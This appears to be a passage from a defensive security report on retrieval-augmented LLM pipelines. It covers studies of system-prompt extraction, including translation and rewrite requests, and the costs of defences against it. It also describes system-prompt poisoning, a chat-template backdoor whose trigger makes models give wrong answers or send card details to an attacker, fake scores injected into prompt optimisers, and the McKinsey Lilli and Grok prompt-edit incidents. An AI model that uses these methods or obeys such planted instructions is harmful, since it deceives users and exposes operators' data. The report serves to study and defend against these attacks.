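Citations can reveal file paths or the names of internal collections. The model's input includes descriptions of the tools it can call, and the model can repeat these like any other text. In the applications that Yang and colleagues found to leak, 5.1% of the prompts contained workflow information such as tool-call patterns, workflow names and parameters.

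Models can also leak their prompts through tool calls. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) got three models to disclose a secret by having them use a tool to save their instructions to a file. A filter that checks only the visible reply could miss such a file.

Microsoft's default prompts for GraphRAG are already public, but a prompt generated by GraphRAG's tuning tool is more sensitive because it can contain passages from the indexed documents.

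### How often prompts leak

Early studies of prompt leakage tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) reports that attack queries exposed the system prompts of most of the custom GPTs tested.

A later and much larger test, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), found that about 92% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to prompt leakage. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues drew a random sample of about 5% from a list of 349,000, excluded 1,813 that were no longer available, and sent the rest a fixed set of attack prompts. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 92.20%, but its list of contributions gives 92.90%, a difference of about 100 GPTs. Both figures cover only one platform and date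 from May 2025 or earlier.

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected attack queries from public sources and sent each query to each application ten times. When they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they accepted it as real only if at least seven of the ten replies had consistent content and two researchers agreed. Consistent replies are weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model might generate much the same plausible but false prompt each time.

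By this standard, 1,064 applications (88.7%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms ranging from 81.0% to 93.5%. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure. At least about 80% of all applications with such instructions therefore leaked, since that would be the share even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had them too.

Nevan, a November 2026 study by Serpa and colleagues, tested models instead of finished applications. Each model's system prompt contained a flag, a random 16-character code, and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to obtain the flag through conversation. An attempt succeeded only if the exact flag appeared in a reply, so partial or encoded leaks didn't count.

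The sample was the 363 text models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The agent obtained the flag from 296 of them (81.5%) and failed to obtain it from 50. The other 17 were unreachable or unsuitable. The agent also obtained the flag from four models released after the list was fixed, for a total of 300.

Most successes took a single message. Requests to translate the instructions into French accounted for 116 of them, and requests to rewrite the instructions in simpler English accounted for 67. French was the first language the agent tried, and each model left the queue after its first leak, so these numbers don't show that French works best.

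The overall rate combines models that differed widely. The 50 that didn't leak include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those that leaked include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3, along with many smaller and older models. Newer versions weren't always safer, since GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked but GPT-5 didn't. In a late phase aimed at the difficult models, about 2,700 more conversations produced only one leak.

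That is encouraging for companies that use the newest models, but it doesn't prove those models are secure. One of the 50, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, never printed the complete flag, yet Serpa and colleagues noticed behaviour that might let an attacker work it out indirectly. They also caution that a model might guard a credit card number more carefully than a meaningless code, and that it might guard secrets less carefully in an application with tools and documents.

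The 81.5% and 88.7% figures aren't directly comparable. Serpa and colleagues counted a model as leaking its prompt if any attempt succeeded, while Yang and colleagues usually required a stable result but accepted text with the same meaning.

### What an attacker learns

Every leaked prompt in the study by Yang and colleagues contained the application's task and operating rules, in enough detail to copy its functions. Smaller shares exposed other material:

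| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Workflow information | 5.1% |
| Text from the application's knowledge base | 4.7% |
| Developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Credentials and other access secrets | 1.6% |
| The platform's own rules against attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% corresponds to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key for a paid map service. Its developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak.

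The rules in a pipeline's prompts can themselves help an attacker. The names of the stages show which components a planted document has to get through. The required output format shows what a later stage will accept, and some injections into a reranker depend on that. If a prompt tells the model to reject passages with web addresses, an attacker who reads it knows to leave the addresses out.

It's less certain how much this knowledge helps later attacks succeed. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 report on the coding assistant Windsurf. By their account, attackers could use what a leaked prompt revealed about the assistant's logic to abuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses and extract sensitive configuration files. They also cite a 2024 vulnerability in an email assistant, where crafted messages exposed the system prompt and bypassed controls on what the assistant could do.

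Both cases show that a leak can be one step in a serious attack, but not how much the leak contributed, because there is no comparison with an attacker who hadn't seen the prompt. In the Windsurf case, better protection for the tool would presumably have stopped the attack even with the prompt exposed. A direct test would run the same attacks on the same pipeline with and without knowledge of its prompts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure how useful a leak is to an attacker, and leave this to future work.

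A leaked prompt probably also helps with some attacks more than others. It should help a lot when an injection has to imitate a particular output format, but very little when an attacker only changes 60 days to 10 on the travel policy page.

### Whether a leak is a vulnerability in itself

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Yet OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* argues that the real risk comes from design mistakes rather than from disclosure of the wording. Examples include storing a password in the prompt and relying on the model to enforce rules about which users may see which records. Attackers can also work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and observing its answers.

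OWASP therefore recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model can't access directly, and enforcing permissions in ordinary software that gives the same result every time. It also recommends an independent check on the model's output.

One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000. According to OWASP, an attacker who learns the limit could bypass it, but that is true only if the chatbot alone enforces it. If the bank's payment software rejects transactions over the limit, the attacker has learned little that a customer couldn't find out by trying one.

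By contrast, Yang and colleagues treat the prompt as valuable intellectual property. Developers may spend a long time refining the wording, which a competitor who obtains the prompt can copy at once. OWASP's advice would have protected the roughly 17 applications with exposed credentials, but it would not have stopped anyone from copying the instructions of the other thousand or so. The prompt can also be useful for reconnaissance, and OWASP acknowledges that disclosure may help an attacker.

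Preventing leaks doesn't fully protect the value of a prompt's wording, though. Yang and colleagues note that other attacks can infer a prompt from an application's inputs and outputs well enough to imitate the application.

The platforms disagree on how serious the problem is. All six acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as vulnerabilities, of medium severity. In its published policy, OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its bug bounty programme on the grounds that they are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

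OWASP has the stronger argument on security. A company that relies on a prompt's secrecy to protect a password or an access rule has a problem even if nobody has extracted the prompt yet. But a company can follow all of OWASP's advice and still have a commercial reason to protect the prompt's wording. Protecting the three sentences that instruct the expenses assistant would hardly be worth the effort. It might be worthwhile if an application's main asset is a long, carefully tested prompt, depending on how much the protection interferes with ordinary use.

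### What the defences cost

Yang and colleagues tested defences with 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries per model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. A language model rated leakage and answer quality from 1 to 10. The table shows selected results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction not to disclose the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
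| Long meaningless text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks the output for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt with optimised vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec, which encodes the prompt inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA, which keeps the prompt and adds trained vectors after a written instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Written instructions preserve answer quality but do little to prevent leaks. PromptObfuscation and SysVec almost eliminate leaks, but the vectors that replace the prompt don't reproduce all of its rules. In a separate test with an agent that retrieves documents, PromptObfuscation made the agent's use of retrieval unreliable. With AREA, the method by Yang and colleagues, the agent worked about as well as it did without a defence.

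AREA takes about nine minutes of training per prompt on one high-end processor. It also needs access to the model's embedding layer, so it doesn't suit a company that only rents a model through a text interface. Its protection weakens under persistent attack. In a deliberately pessimistic test, Yang and colleagues used the real prompt to pick the best attack queries from each round. After 90 rounds, the semantic similarity between the output and the prompt reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases.

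PromptKeeper lost quality because it flagged many normal answers as leaks. It relies on ordinary answers being statistically similar, but answers to open-ended questions vary a great deal. Prompt injection detectors don't solve the problem either. DataSentinel, for example, caught only 38.3% of the leak attempts, probably because a request to repeat earlier text doesn't look like an attempt to take over the model.

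AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, examines the user's queries before they reach the model. A classifier first checks each query alone. AdvGuard then links queries with similar meanings into a graph, and a second classifier looks for patterns typical of repeated, reworded attempts to extract the prompt. Nayan and colleagues compared AdvGuard with two general-purpose detectors on four kinds of attack mixed into ordinary queries.

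| Detector | Attack queries caught | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 34.9% to 96.9% | 3.4% to 12.5% |
| LLMGuard | 71.3% to 96.4% | 0.7% to 7.0% |
| AdvGuard | 91.1% to 100% | 0% to 3.4% |

The comparison favours AdvGuard somewhat, because Nayan and colleagues trained it to detect leakage and used the other two without tuning. They also placed it in front of GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 during two automated attacks. Exact-match scores, which had ranged from 0.73 to 0.95, fell to at most 0.01. All four models are small or old, and PromptKeeper did about as well in this test, although it did poorly when Yang and colleagues tested it. The two studies used different attacks and models, so a company would have to test a defence on its own application.

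With a false-alarm rate of about 3%, most alarms would be false if attacks were much rarer than in these tests, where one query in ten was an attack. If a company's assistant received 100,000 queries and 100 were attacks, a detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest would raise 3,097 alarms, of which 2,997 would be false. When AdvGuard's second classifier flags a group of queries by mistake, the system also blocks the user's later queries in that session.

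The published false-alarm rates also seem inconsistent. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the first classifier alone wrongly flagged 18.3% of ordinary queries, but the full system flagged 3.2%. Since the first classifier can block a query by itself, adding later stages should not remove those false alarms.

The graph analysis begins only after about 30 related queries, so only the first classifier checks a single message. Most of the successful conversations in Nevan consisted of one message. Of the 300 successes, 170 involved a language other than English, but Nayan and colleagues tested only English prompts. They also exclude attacks that arrive through documents or tools. If a wiki page contained an instruction for the generator to include its system prompt in the answer, AdvGuard would check only the employee's harmless question about receipts.

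## How internal prompts can be changed

To change an internal prompt, an attacker needs write access to where the company stores it, or influence over a person, file or program that supplies it. This is harder than reading the prompt, which an attacker can sometimes do by asking for it. The extra effort can be worthwhile because a changed prompt can do more damage than an injected instruction.

An instruction injected through a poisoned wiki page affects only the requests for which the retriever selects that page. If an attacker instead adds a line to the expenses assistant's system prompt saying that receipts are due within 10 days, the software sends that line with every question, whatever the retriever finds, and the attacker needs no further access. The line also looks like normal configuration, because developers often put company rules in system prompts.

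The wiki page still gives 60 days, so an employee who opens the link would notice the discrepancy. Changes to the other prompts could be harder to spot. An altered sorting instruction could make the reranker favour one author's pages, and an altered extraction prompt could fill a graph with false relations that remain after somebody restores the prompt.

### One altered prompt, many wrong answers

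Li, Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define this attack formally. They write s_t for the original system prompt, s_p for the altered one, X for a set of user inputs, and f for the model's output:

```
for every input x in X:   f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x)
```

The definition is so broad that even a developer correcting a mistake in a prompt meets it, because X can contain a single question and the new output only has to be different. A change is an attack if an unauthorised person made it or if someone made it to cause harm, but the formula includes neither condition.

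Li and colleagues altered prompts in three ways. Brute-force poisoning adds instructions that contradict the task. Adaptive in-context poisoning adds worked examples with wrong answers, and adaptive chain-of-thought poisoning also gives those examples faulty reasoning leading to the wrong answer. A helper model wrote the additions, taking about two seconds for the instructions and around five minutes for the examples.

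The tests covered two models that reason step by step before answering (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) and two settings without such reasoning (Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and GPT-4o-mini). The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH and the programming exercises in HumanEval. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the software sent each task as a separate request.

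| Model | Task | Original prompt | Contrary instructions | Wrong examples | Wrong examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MATH | 93.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HumanEval | 95.7% | 8.5% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | MATH | 91.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | HumanEval | 97.0% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | MATH | 89.6% | 25.2% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
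| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | HumanEval | 89.0% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 76.4% | 37.4% | 40.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval | 90.2% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 23.2% |

Li and colleagues say the worked examples were slightly more effective in some cases, particularly on HumanEval, but in their table the contrary instructions did the most damage on HumanEval in every setting. They also conclude that mathematics is more vulnerable than programming, but that holds only for the two reasoning models.

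The effect was usually weaker in long conversations, and weakest when the altered prompt was an ordinary opening message instead of a separate system prompt. In that setting, wrong examples with reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MATH only from 79.6% to 62.4%. The reasoning models' accuracy recovered little, mostly staying below 15% even after 500 turns. Repeating the original system prompt in every user message didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash.

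Li and colleagues assume that the attacker already has write access, so their experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could alter a prompt. They list ways to get that access, including software flaws, compromised libraries and intercepted network traffic, but don't test any. Users would also quickly notice a collapse this large and stop using the assistant, since Gemini solved only 4 of the 500 problems (0.8%).

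A model that gives wrong answers after contrary instructions is following its system prompt, so these results partly measure how well models follow instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that follows instructions less well, was much less affected. In one conversation setting, its accuracy on MATH rose from 21.2% to 26.0% with the faulty examples.

### Templates that change the prompt only sometimes

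An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would change only a few answers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested a change of this kind. A chat template is a small program that comes with a model and converts the system prompt and the conversation into the exact format that the model expects. For open models that companies run on their own computers, the template often comes in the same file as the model. Other people frequently compress these files for smaller machines and republish them, and anyone who does so can alter the template:

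```
if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase:
    model input = attacker's instruction + normal input
otherwise:
    model input = normal input
```

The attacker needs to add fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. The attacker's instruction comes before the developer's system prompt, and the developer's copy of that prompt remains unchanged.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models on short factual questions. They altered the template so that the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when both the altered template and the trigger were present. With only one of them present, accuracy differed from the baseline by an average of 1.7 percentage points. One triggered model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted his son to become a doctor, but the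 correct answer was a priest.

The paper describes its scoring as exact match, but the scoring was probably looser, because the published answers are full sentences and the reference answers are short phrases. This shouldn't affect the comparison much if all four conditions used the same scoring.

In a pipeline, one model file may serve the rewriter, the reranker and the generator, so one altered template could affect all of them. The trigger might also come from a retrieved passage instead of the user, since many pipelines put the passages in the same message as the question. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated something similar with a shopping agent, where the trigger was the wording of an online payment form. The agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker's server in all four trials that reached the form, and in none of the three that didn't.

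Marking retrieved text as untrusted made no measurable difference in tests on AgentDojo, because the attacker's instruction doesn't arrive in retrieved text. Security scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, raised no warning about an altered file because they check for malicious code, and the file's template contains only ordinary formatting commands. A flaw found in the llama-cpp-python library in 2024 allowed templates to run harmful code, but fixing it doesn't prevent an attack that only adds text.

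Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Fogel and colleagues argue that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit, although they acknowledge finding only a correlation. In the AgentDojo tests, the attack succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral-8B but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often stuck to the user's task or used up its token budget while reasoning.

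A newer model might refuse an instruction to mislead users, but it has no reason to refuse a line that gives the wrong deadline for receipts, and it cannot tell that the developer didn't write that line. Training a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over retrieved text helps against injection, but it could make the model more likely to rely on a false line in the system prompt than on the correct wiki page.

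A changed prompt may also leave the answers correct. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) examines chatbots whose system prompts direct them to draw out personal details by asking directly, offering the user a benefit, or seeming to share something in return. Checking the facts in such a chatbot's answers wouldn't reveal the change to its prompt.

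### McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli, an assistant for its own staff, in 2023. According to an early 2025 interview quoted by The Stack, Lilli searched the firm's documents by meaning and by keyword, reordered the results with a commercial reranker, filtered them for relevance, and wrote an answer with citations. It was much like the pipelines in this report, but had tens of thousands of users.

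The main source on the break-in is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026. CodeWall sells automated security testing, and its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. CodeWall says an AI agent found on 28 February that Lilli's technical documentation was public and that 22 of more than 200 access points required no login.

One of these access points saved users' searches to a database. The software passed the search text safely, as a parameter, but pasted the field names straight into the database command. An outsider could therefore put commands in a field name, a form of SQL injection. CodeWall says this gave its agent read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

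CodeWall says Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command and without changing any code. It doesn't claim that its agent rewrote any. McKinsey responded in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), and some further details come from the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

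| CodeWall's claim | McKinsey's response |
|---|---|
| A flaw let an outsider into Lilli without logging in | Confirmed a vulnerability and said it fixed it within hours, without describing it |
| The agent could read and write the whole production database | Nothing on this in the statement |
| 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were exposed | Found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk" |
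| An attacker could have rewritten the system prompts | Nothing on this in the statement |

The two accounts may not contradict each other. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a commentary, points out that CodeWall describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what its investigation found people had accessed. It also notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof, but considers the flaw itself credible. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before publication. If so, a serious error about the prompts is less likely, but this claim also comes from Price.

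CodeWall's post lists "95 configs across 12 model types", which include both system prompts and model settings, among the things its agent found beyond the database. The post discusses the rewritable prompts separately and gives no number for them. Later reports were more specific. The Stack quoted a security director at another company who referred to "95 writable system prompts", and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* repeated that number as fact. CodeWall's post doesn't establish that all 95 configs were prompts or that all of them could be changed.

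CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but that depends on whether the company records changes to its database. Many databases can record every change to a table. With this turned on, the company would have a record of the edit, though someone would still have to look at it.

### An edit from inside the company

An insider can change an internal prompt without exploiting a software flaw. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political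 topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review process.

xAI did not say who made the change or how they avoided the review. Its promise to stop employees from modifying prompts without review suggests an insider. Grok itself told users that a rogue employee was responsible, but a chatbot's account of its own company isn't evidence. The February before, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, an xAI co-founder blamed that on an unapproved edit by an employee.

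People noticed the May edit because it affected Grok's replies on subjects unrelated to South Africa. The edit might have lasted longer if it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa.

After the incident, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts, promised extra checks on employees' changes, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders comment on official changes, but it helps against unauthorised ones only if the published text matches what the software sends to the model, which outsiders can't easily verify.

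### Prompts that software rewrites

Some companies use a prompt optimiser to write their prompts. A language model receives a batch of user questions, the system's answers and a score for each answer. It then writes an improved system prompt, and the process repeats. Anyone who can influence the questions or the scores can therefore influence the prompt without permission to edit it.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested this with GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the optimiser. They optimised the prompt on harmful requests for 50 rounds, then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of other harmful requests that the assistant fulfilled. The rate comes from the worst of the 50 prompts, so a company that kept a different one might see a smaller effect.

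| What the attacker or the company supplied | Success rate before | Highest rate during optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, genuine helpfulness scores | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful questions, genuine correctness scores | 8% | 27% |
| Harmful questions, scores that reward harm | 7% | 54% |
| Harmful questions with fake scores inside them | 7% | 30% |
| The same, with genuine correctness scores | 8% | 56% |

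Harmful questions alone did not make the assistant less safe when the optimiser received genuine helpfulness scores. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to emphasise safety more. But a score that measured only correctness led to less safe prompts, even though nobody had manipulated it.

Faking scores requires less access than controlling the real ones. The attacker includes a high rating in a harmful question, formatted like the system's own feedback, and the optimiser treats it as genuine. This is in effect a prompt injection whose result stays in the system prompt after the injected text is gone.

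When only 10% of the questions came from the attacker, the success rate rose from 8% to 18%. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the first row of the table, where all the questions were harmful. A better comparison would use the same mixture without fake scores, because the ordinary questions might also have changed the prompt.

Enclosing each question in labels, so that the optimiser could tell it apart from the real feedback, reduced the highest rate from 30% to 15%, but the test didn't cover imitated labels. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using several independent scores and investigating any disagreement between them, but did not test this.

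The study measured harmful compliance, not false answers from a retrieval pipeline. The same process could plausibly affect the expenses assistant if an optimiser learned from employees' ratings and someone repeatedly gave high ratings to answers that stated a 10-day deadline.

### Controls on prompt changes

A version history keeps every version of a prompt, with its author, its date and the reason for the change. Many companies already keep one for code, and prompts can go in the same system. If the software also records which prompt version was used for each answer, a company that discovers the false deadline can look up which employees received it as well as restore the old text.

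Review means a second person must approve each change before it goes live. The reviewer needs to see the old and new wording side by side, and preferably the complete text the model will receive, including worked examples and the output of the chat template. The publishing software should enforce the approval, because a rule that employees can skip offers little protection against a malicious employee.

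A signature check can catch edits that bypass both. A hash function turns a text into a short string that changes if even one character of the text changes. The company signs that string with a private key, and the pipeline checks it before using the prompt:

```
on release:    hash = SHA-256(prompt name + version + text)
               signature = sign(hash, private key)

on each load:  compute the hash again from the stored text
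               check the signature with the public key
               check that the version is the current one
               if a check fails: raise an alarm and do not use the text
```

A plain hash isn't enough if it is stored in the same database as the prompt, since an attacker who can change the prompt can also change the hash. The private signing key and the record of the current version therefore have to stay outside the running application. Without that record, an attacker could restore an old prompt with a known weakness, because its signature would still be valid. The integrity check also has to cover everything else that shapes the model's input, such as templates and tool descriptions. Li and colleagues also recommend signatures or checksums but don't test them.

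Fogel and colleagues published a tool that compares a downloaded template with the original supplier's. They consider this impractical on a large scale because many companies customise their templates for good reasons, and each customisation would raise an alarm. A company with only a few models can avoid most of these alarms by reviewing its own version once and signing it. A site like Hugging Face could automatically scan templates for suspicious patterns. Fogel and colleagues say that simple rules would have caught their altered files, but an attacker could disguise the trigger to evade such rules. Closer inspection still seems feasible, because the site's 1.8 million files in this format contain only 3,130 distinct templates.

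Separate write permissions limit what an attacker can do through a flaw in the application. The account used to answer questions needs to read prompts and perhaps save searches, but only the publishing software needs permission to change prompts. If Lilli's search feature had used an account without that permission, the flaw CodeWall describes could still have exposed data, but it shouldn't have allowed anyone to rewrite the prompts.

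Finally, a company can run a fixed set of test questions after each change and compare the answers with approved ones. It should also run them on the live system at regular intervals, since an attacker won't announce a change. If a change affects a share p of questions, and the n test questions are a random sample of what users ask, the chance that at least one of them is affected is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
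```

If a change affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 test questions has a 63% chance of including at least one affected question, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. A random sample may still miss a few important facts, so the test set should also contain a question about each of them, including the deadline for receipts. When a prompt optimiser makes the changes, the tests need to measure something other than the score it optimises. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the fake scores lowered the average helpfulness score only from 0.61 to 0.57, while the rate of harmful compliance rose sharply.

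The next table shows how far each control helps against the four ways of changing a prompt.

| Control | Database flaw | Insider edit | Altered template | Manipulated optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Helps to undo the change if the attacker can't edit the history | Helps to trace and undo it | Helps only if it includes templates | Helps to undo it |
| Review | No protection, because the edit bypasses it | Blocks it unless the reviewer misses it or takes part | Works if somebody reads the template | Catches obvious changes, but harmful wording can look reasonable |
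| Signature check | Blocks altered text | No protection if the insider can get the text signed | Blocks later changes, but not a template altered before signing | No protection if the company signs the optimiser's output automatically |
| Separate write permissions | Blocks it if the flaw gives access only to the restricted account | Reduces the number of people who could do it | No protection | Helps only if the optimiser can't publish its own prompts |
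| Test questions | Detects it if a question is affected | Detects it if a question is affected | Usually misses it unless a question contains the trigger | Detects it if the tests cover the behaviour that changed |

None of these controls covers an attack that Li and colleagues list, in which the attacker changes text between the application and the model. An encrypted connection normally protects against this, but a compromised library inside the application could still alter a prompt after the signature check.

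Restoring the correct prompt doesn't fix the graph entries and saved conversations that the pipeline produced with the wrong one. If each stored item records which version of the prompt produced it, the company can delete and rebuild only the affected items instead of the whole graph.

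## Limiting the influence of any one document

A generator normally receives all the retrieved passages in one input, so a single planted passage can outweigh the rest, especially if it contains an instruction to disregard them. Some defences limit the effect on the answer of any bad passage that reaches the generator. Others try to remove the passage first, or compare it with information the model learned in training.

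### One answer per passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage in a separate call and software combines the answers. An instruction in one passage to disregard the others has no effect, because that call contains no other passages.

For multiple-choice questions, the software can count votes. Free text is harder, because "60 days" and "within sixty days of the trip" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a page that repeats "10 days" a hundred times adds only one to the count. It then discards the rare keywords, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, without the passages.

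A second version combines the outputs of the separate calls while the model writes. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities from all the calls. A probability can't exceed 1, so no passage can add more than 1 to a token's total.

### The voting guarantee

Counting votes makes it possible to prove that an attacker can't change certain answers. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the runner-up has b, and the attacker controls m of the k passages. The worst case is that all m would have supported the leader and now support the runner-up:

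```
leader:      a → a − m
runner-up:   b → b + m

the leader still wins if   a − m > b + m
that is, if                a − b > 2m
```

Every other answer starts with no more votes than the runner-up, so the same condition covers those too.

Suppose the expenses assistant retrieves ten passages. Seven give a deadline of 60 days, two outdated ones give 30, and one doesn't mention a deadline. The 60-day deadline therefore leads by a margin of 5 passages.

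| Corrupted passages (m) | 2m | Worst-case vote, 60 days to 30 days | Is 60 days safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 5 | No |

An attacker would need four passages to make the assistant answer "10 days", which starts with no votes, but three are enough to make it give the outdated answer.

Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the honest passages that remain, and require a margin greater than m. With two corrupted passages, the remaining votes in the example are 5 to 2 at worst, a margin of 3, so the conclusion is the same. Their version can be less pessimistic when the attacker only adds documents, because the added documents push out the lowest-ranked passages, which may not have supported the leader.

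The rule also applies to a vote that may already include corrupted passages. An operator who sees a vote of 7 to 2 and knows that at most two passages are corrupted can conclude that the same answer would have won without the corruption.

For free text, the certification procedure finds the keywords an attacker could add or remove, generates an answer for every possible combination, and takes the worst one. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose answer is correct and provably stays correct. With one corrupted passage out of ten, the keyword version reached 38% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and 26% on NQ, both with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. On multiple-choice news questions, certified accuracy was 71%, but fell to 59% if the attacker could edit an existing passage instead of adding one.

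The next table shows how often two actual attacks succeeded, again with one corrupted passage out of ten and 100 questions per dataset. Both models date from 2023.

| Model and dataset | False facts: no defence → keyword version | Injected instruction: no defence → keyword version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 80% → 15% | 66% → 15% |
| Mistral-7B, NQ | 37% → 12% | 85% → 11% |
| Llama-2-7B, RealtimeQA | 76% → 11% | 97% → 12% |
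| Llama-2-7B, NQ | 38% → 9% | 93% → 10% |

Mistral-7B still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under either attack, far more than the certified 38%. The difference consists of questions it answered correctly under these two attacks but might get wrong under a better one.

### What the guarantee assumes

RobustRAG starts after retrieval, so a separate defense has to keep the number of corrupted passages small. If five of the ten retrieved passages are corrupted, certified accuracy is zero. With k = 5, PoisonedRAG's five planted texts could leave no votes from uncorrupted passages.

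The limit also applies to each passage rather than each document, so one long document can supply several passages, as the email in EchoLeak was designed to do. A pipeline could accept only one passage per document, or per author, but this requires a reliable record of who wrote what.

Using a language model as a reranker could also undermine the guarantee. The proof for added documents assumes that they don't change the order of the legitimate ones. If an injected instruction makes the reranker promote outdated pages, one planted passage could change several votes.

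Enough unpoisoned passages must also contain the answer. That is plausible for a web search about a well-known fact, but the receipts deadline may appear on only one wiki page. The vote is then 1 to 0, and a single planted page makes it a tie. RobustRAG's keyword threshold doesn't help. With the settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in a fifth of the answers or in three, whichever is fewer. If only two passages produce an answer, both "60" and "10" pass, and the model has to choose between them.

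The voting rule protects the leading answer whether or not it's true, so if most of the honest pages are out of date, it protects the outdated deadline.

### What isolation costs

With ten passages, the keyword version needs eleven model calls instead of one. The calls are short and can run in parallel, so the delay grows less than the number of calls does. Xiang and colleagues found that answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long with Mistral-7B on one processor.

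With no attack, the keyword version raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 71% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 65.4% to 56.4%.

Isolating passages also prevents the system from answering questions that need facts from several of them. Suppose one page names Finance as the department for travel receipts and another gives the location of Finance's office. Neither page alone answers "Where is the office that handles travel receipts?", so the calls for both pages should return "I don't know". The same separation blocks the claims that InceptionRAG splits across passages.

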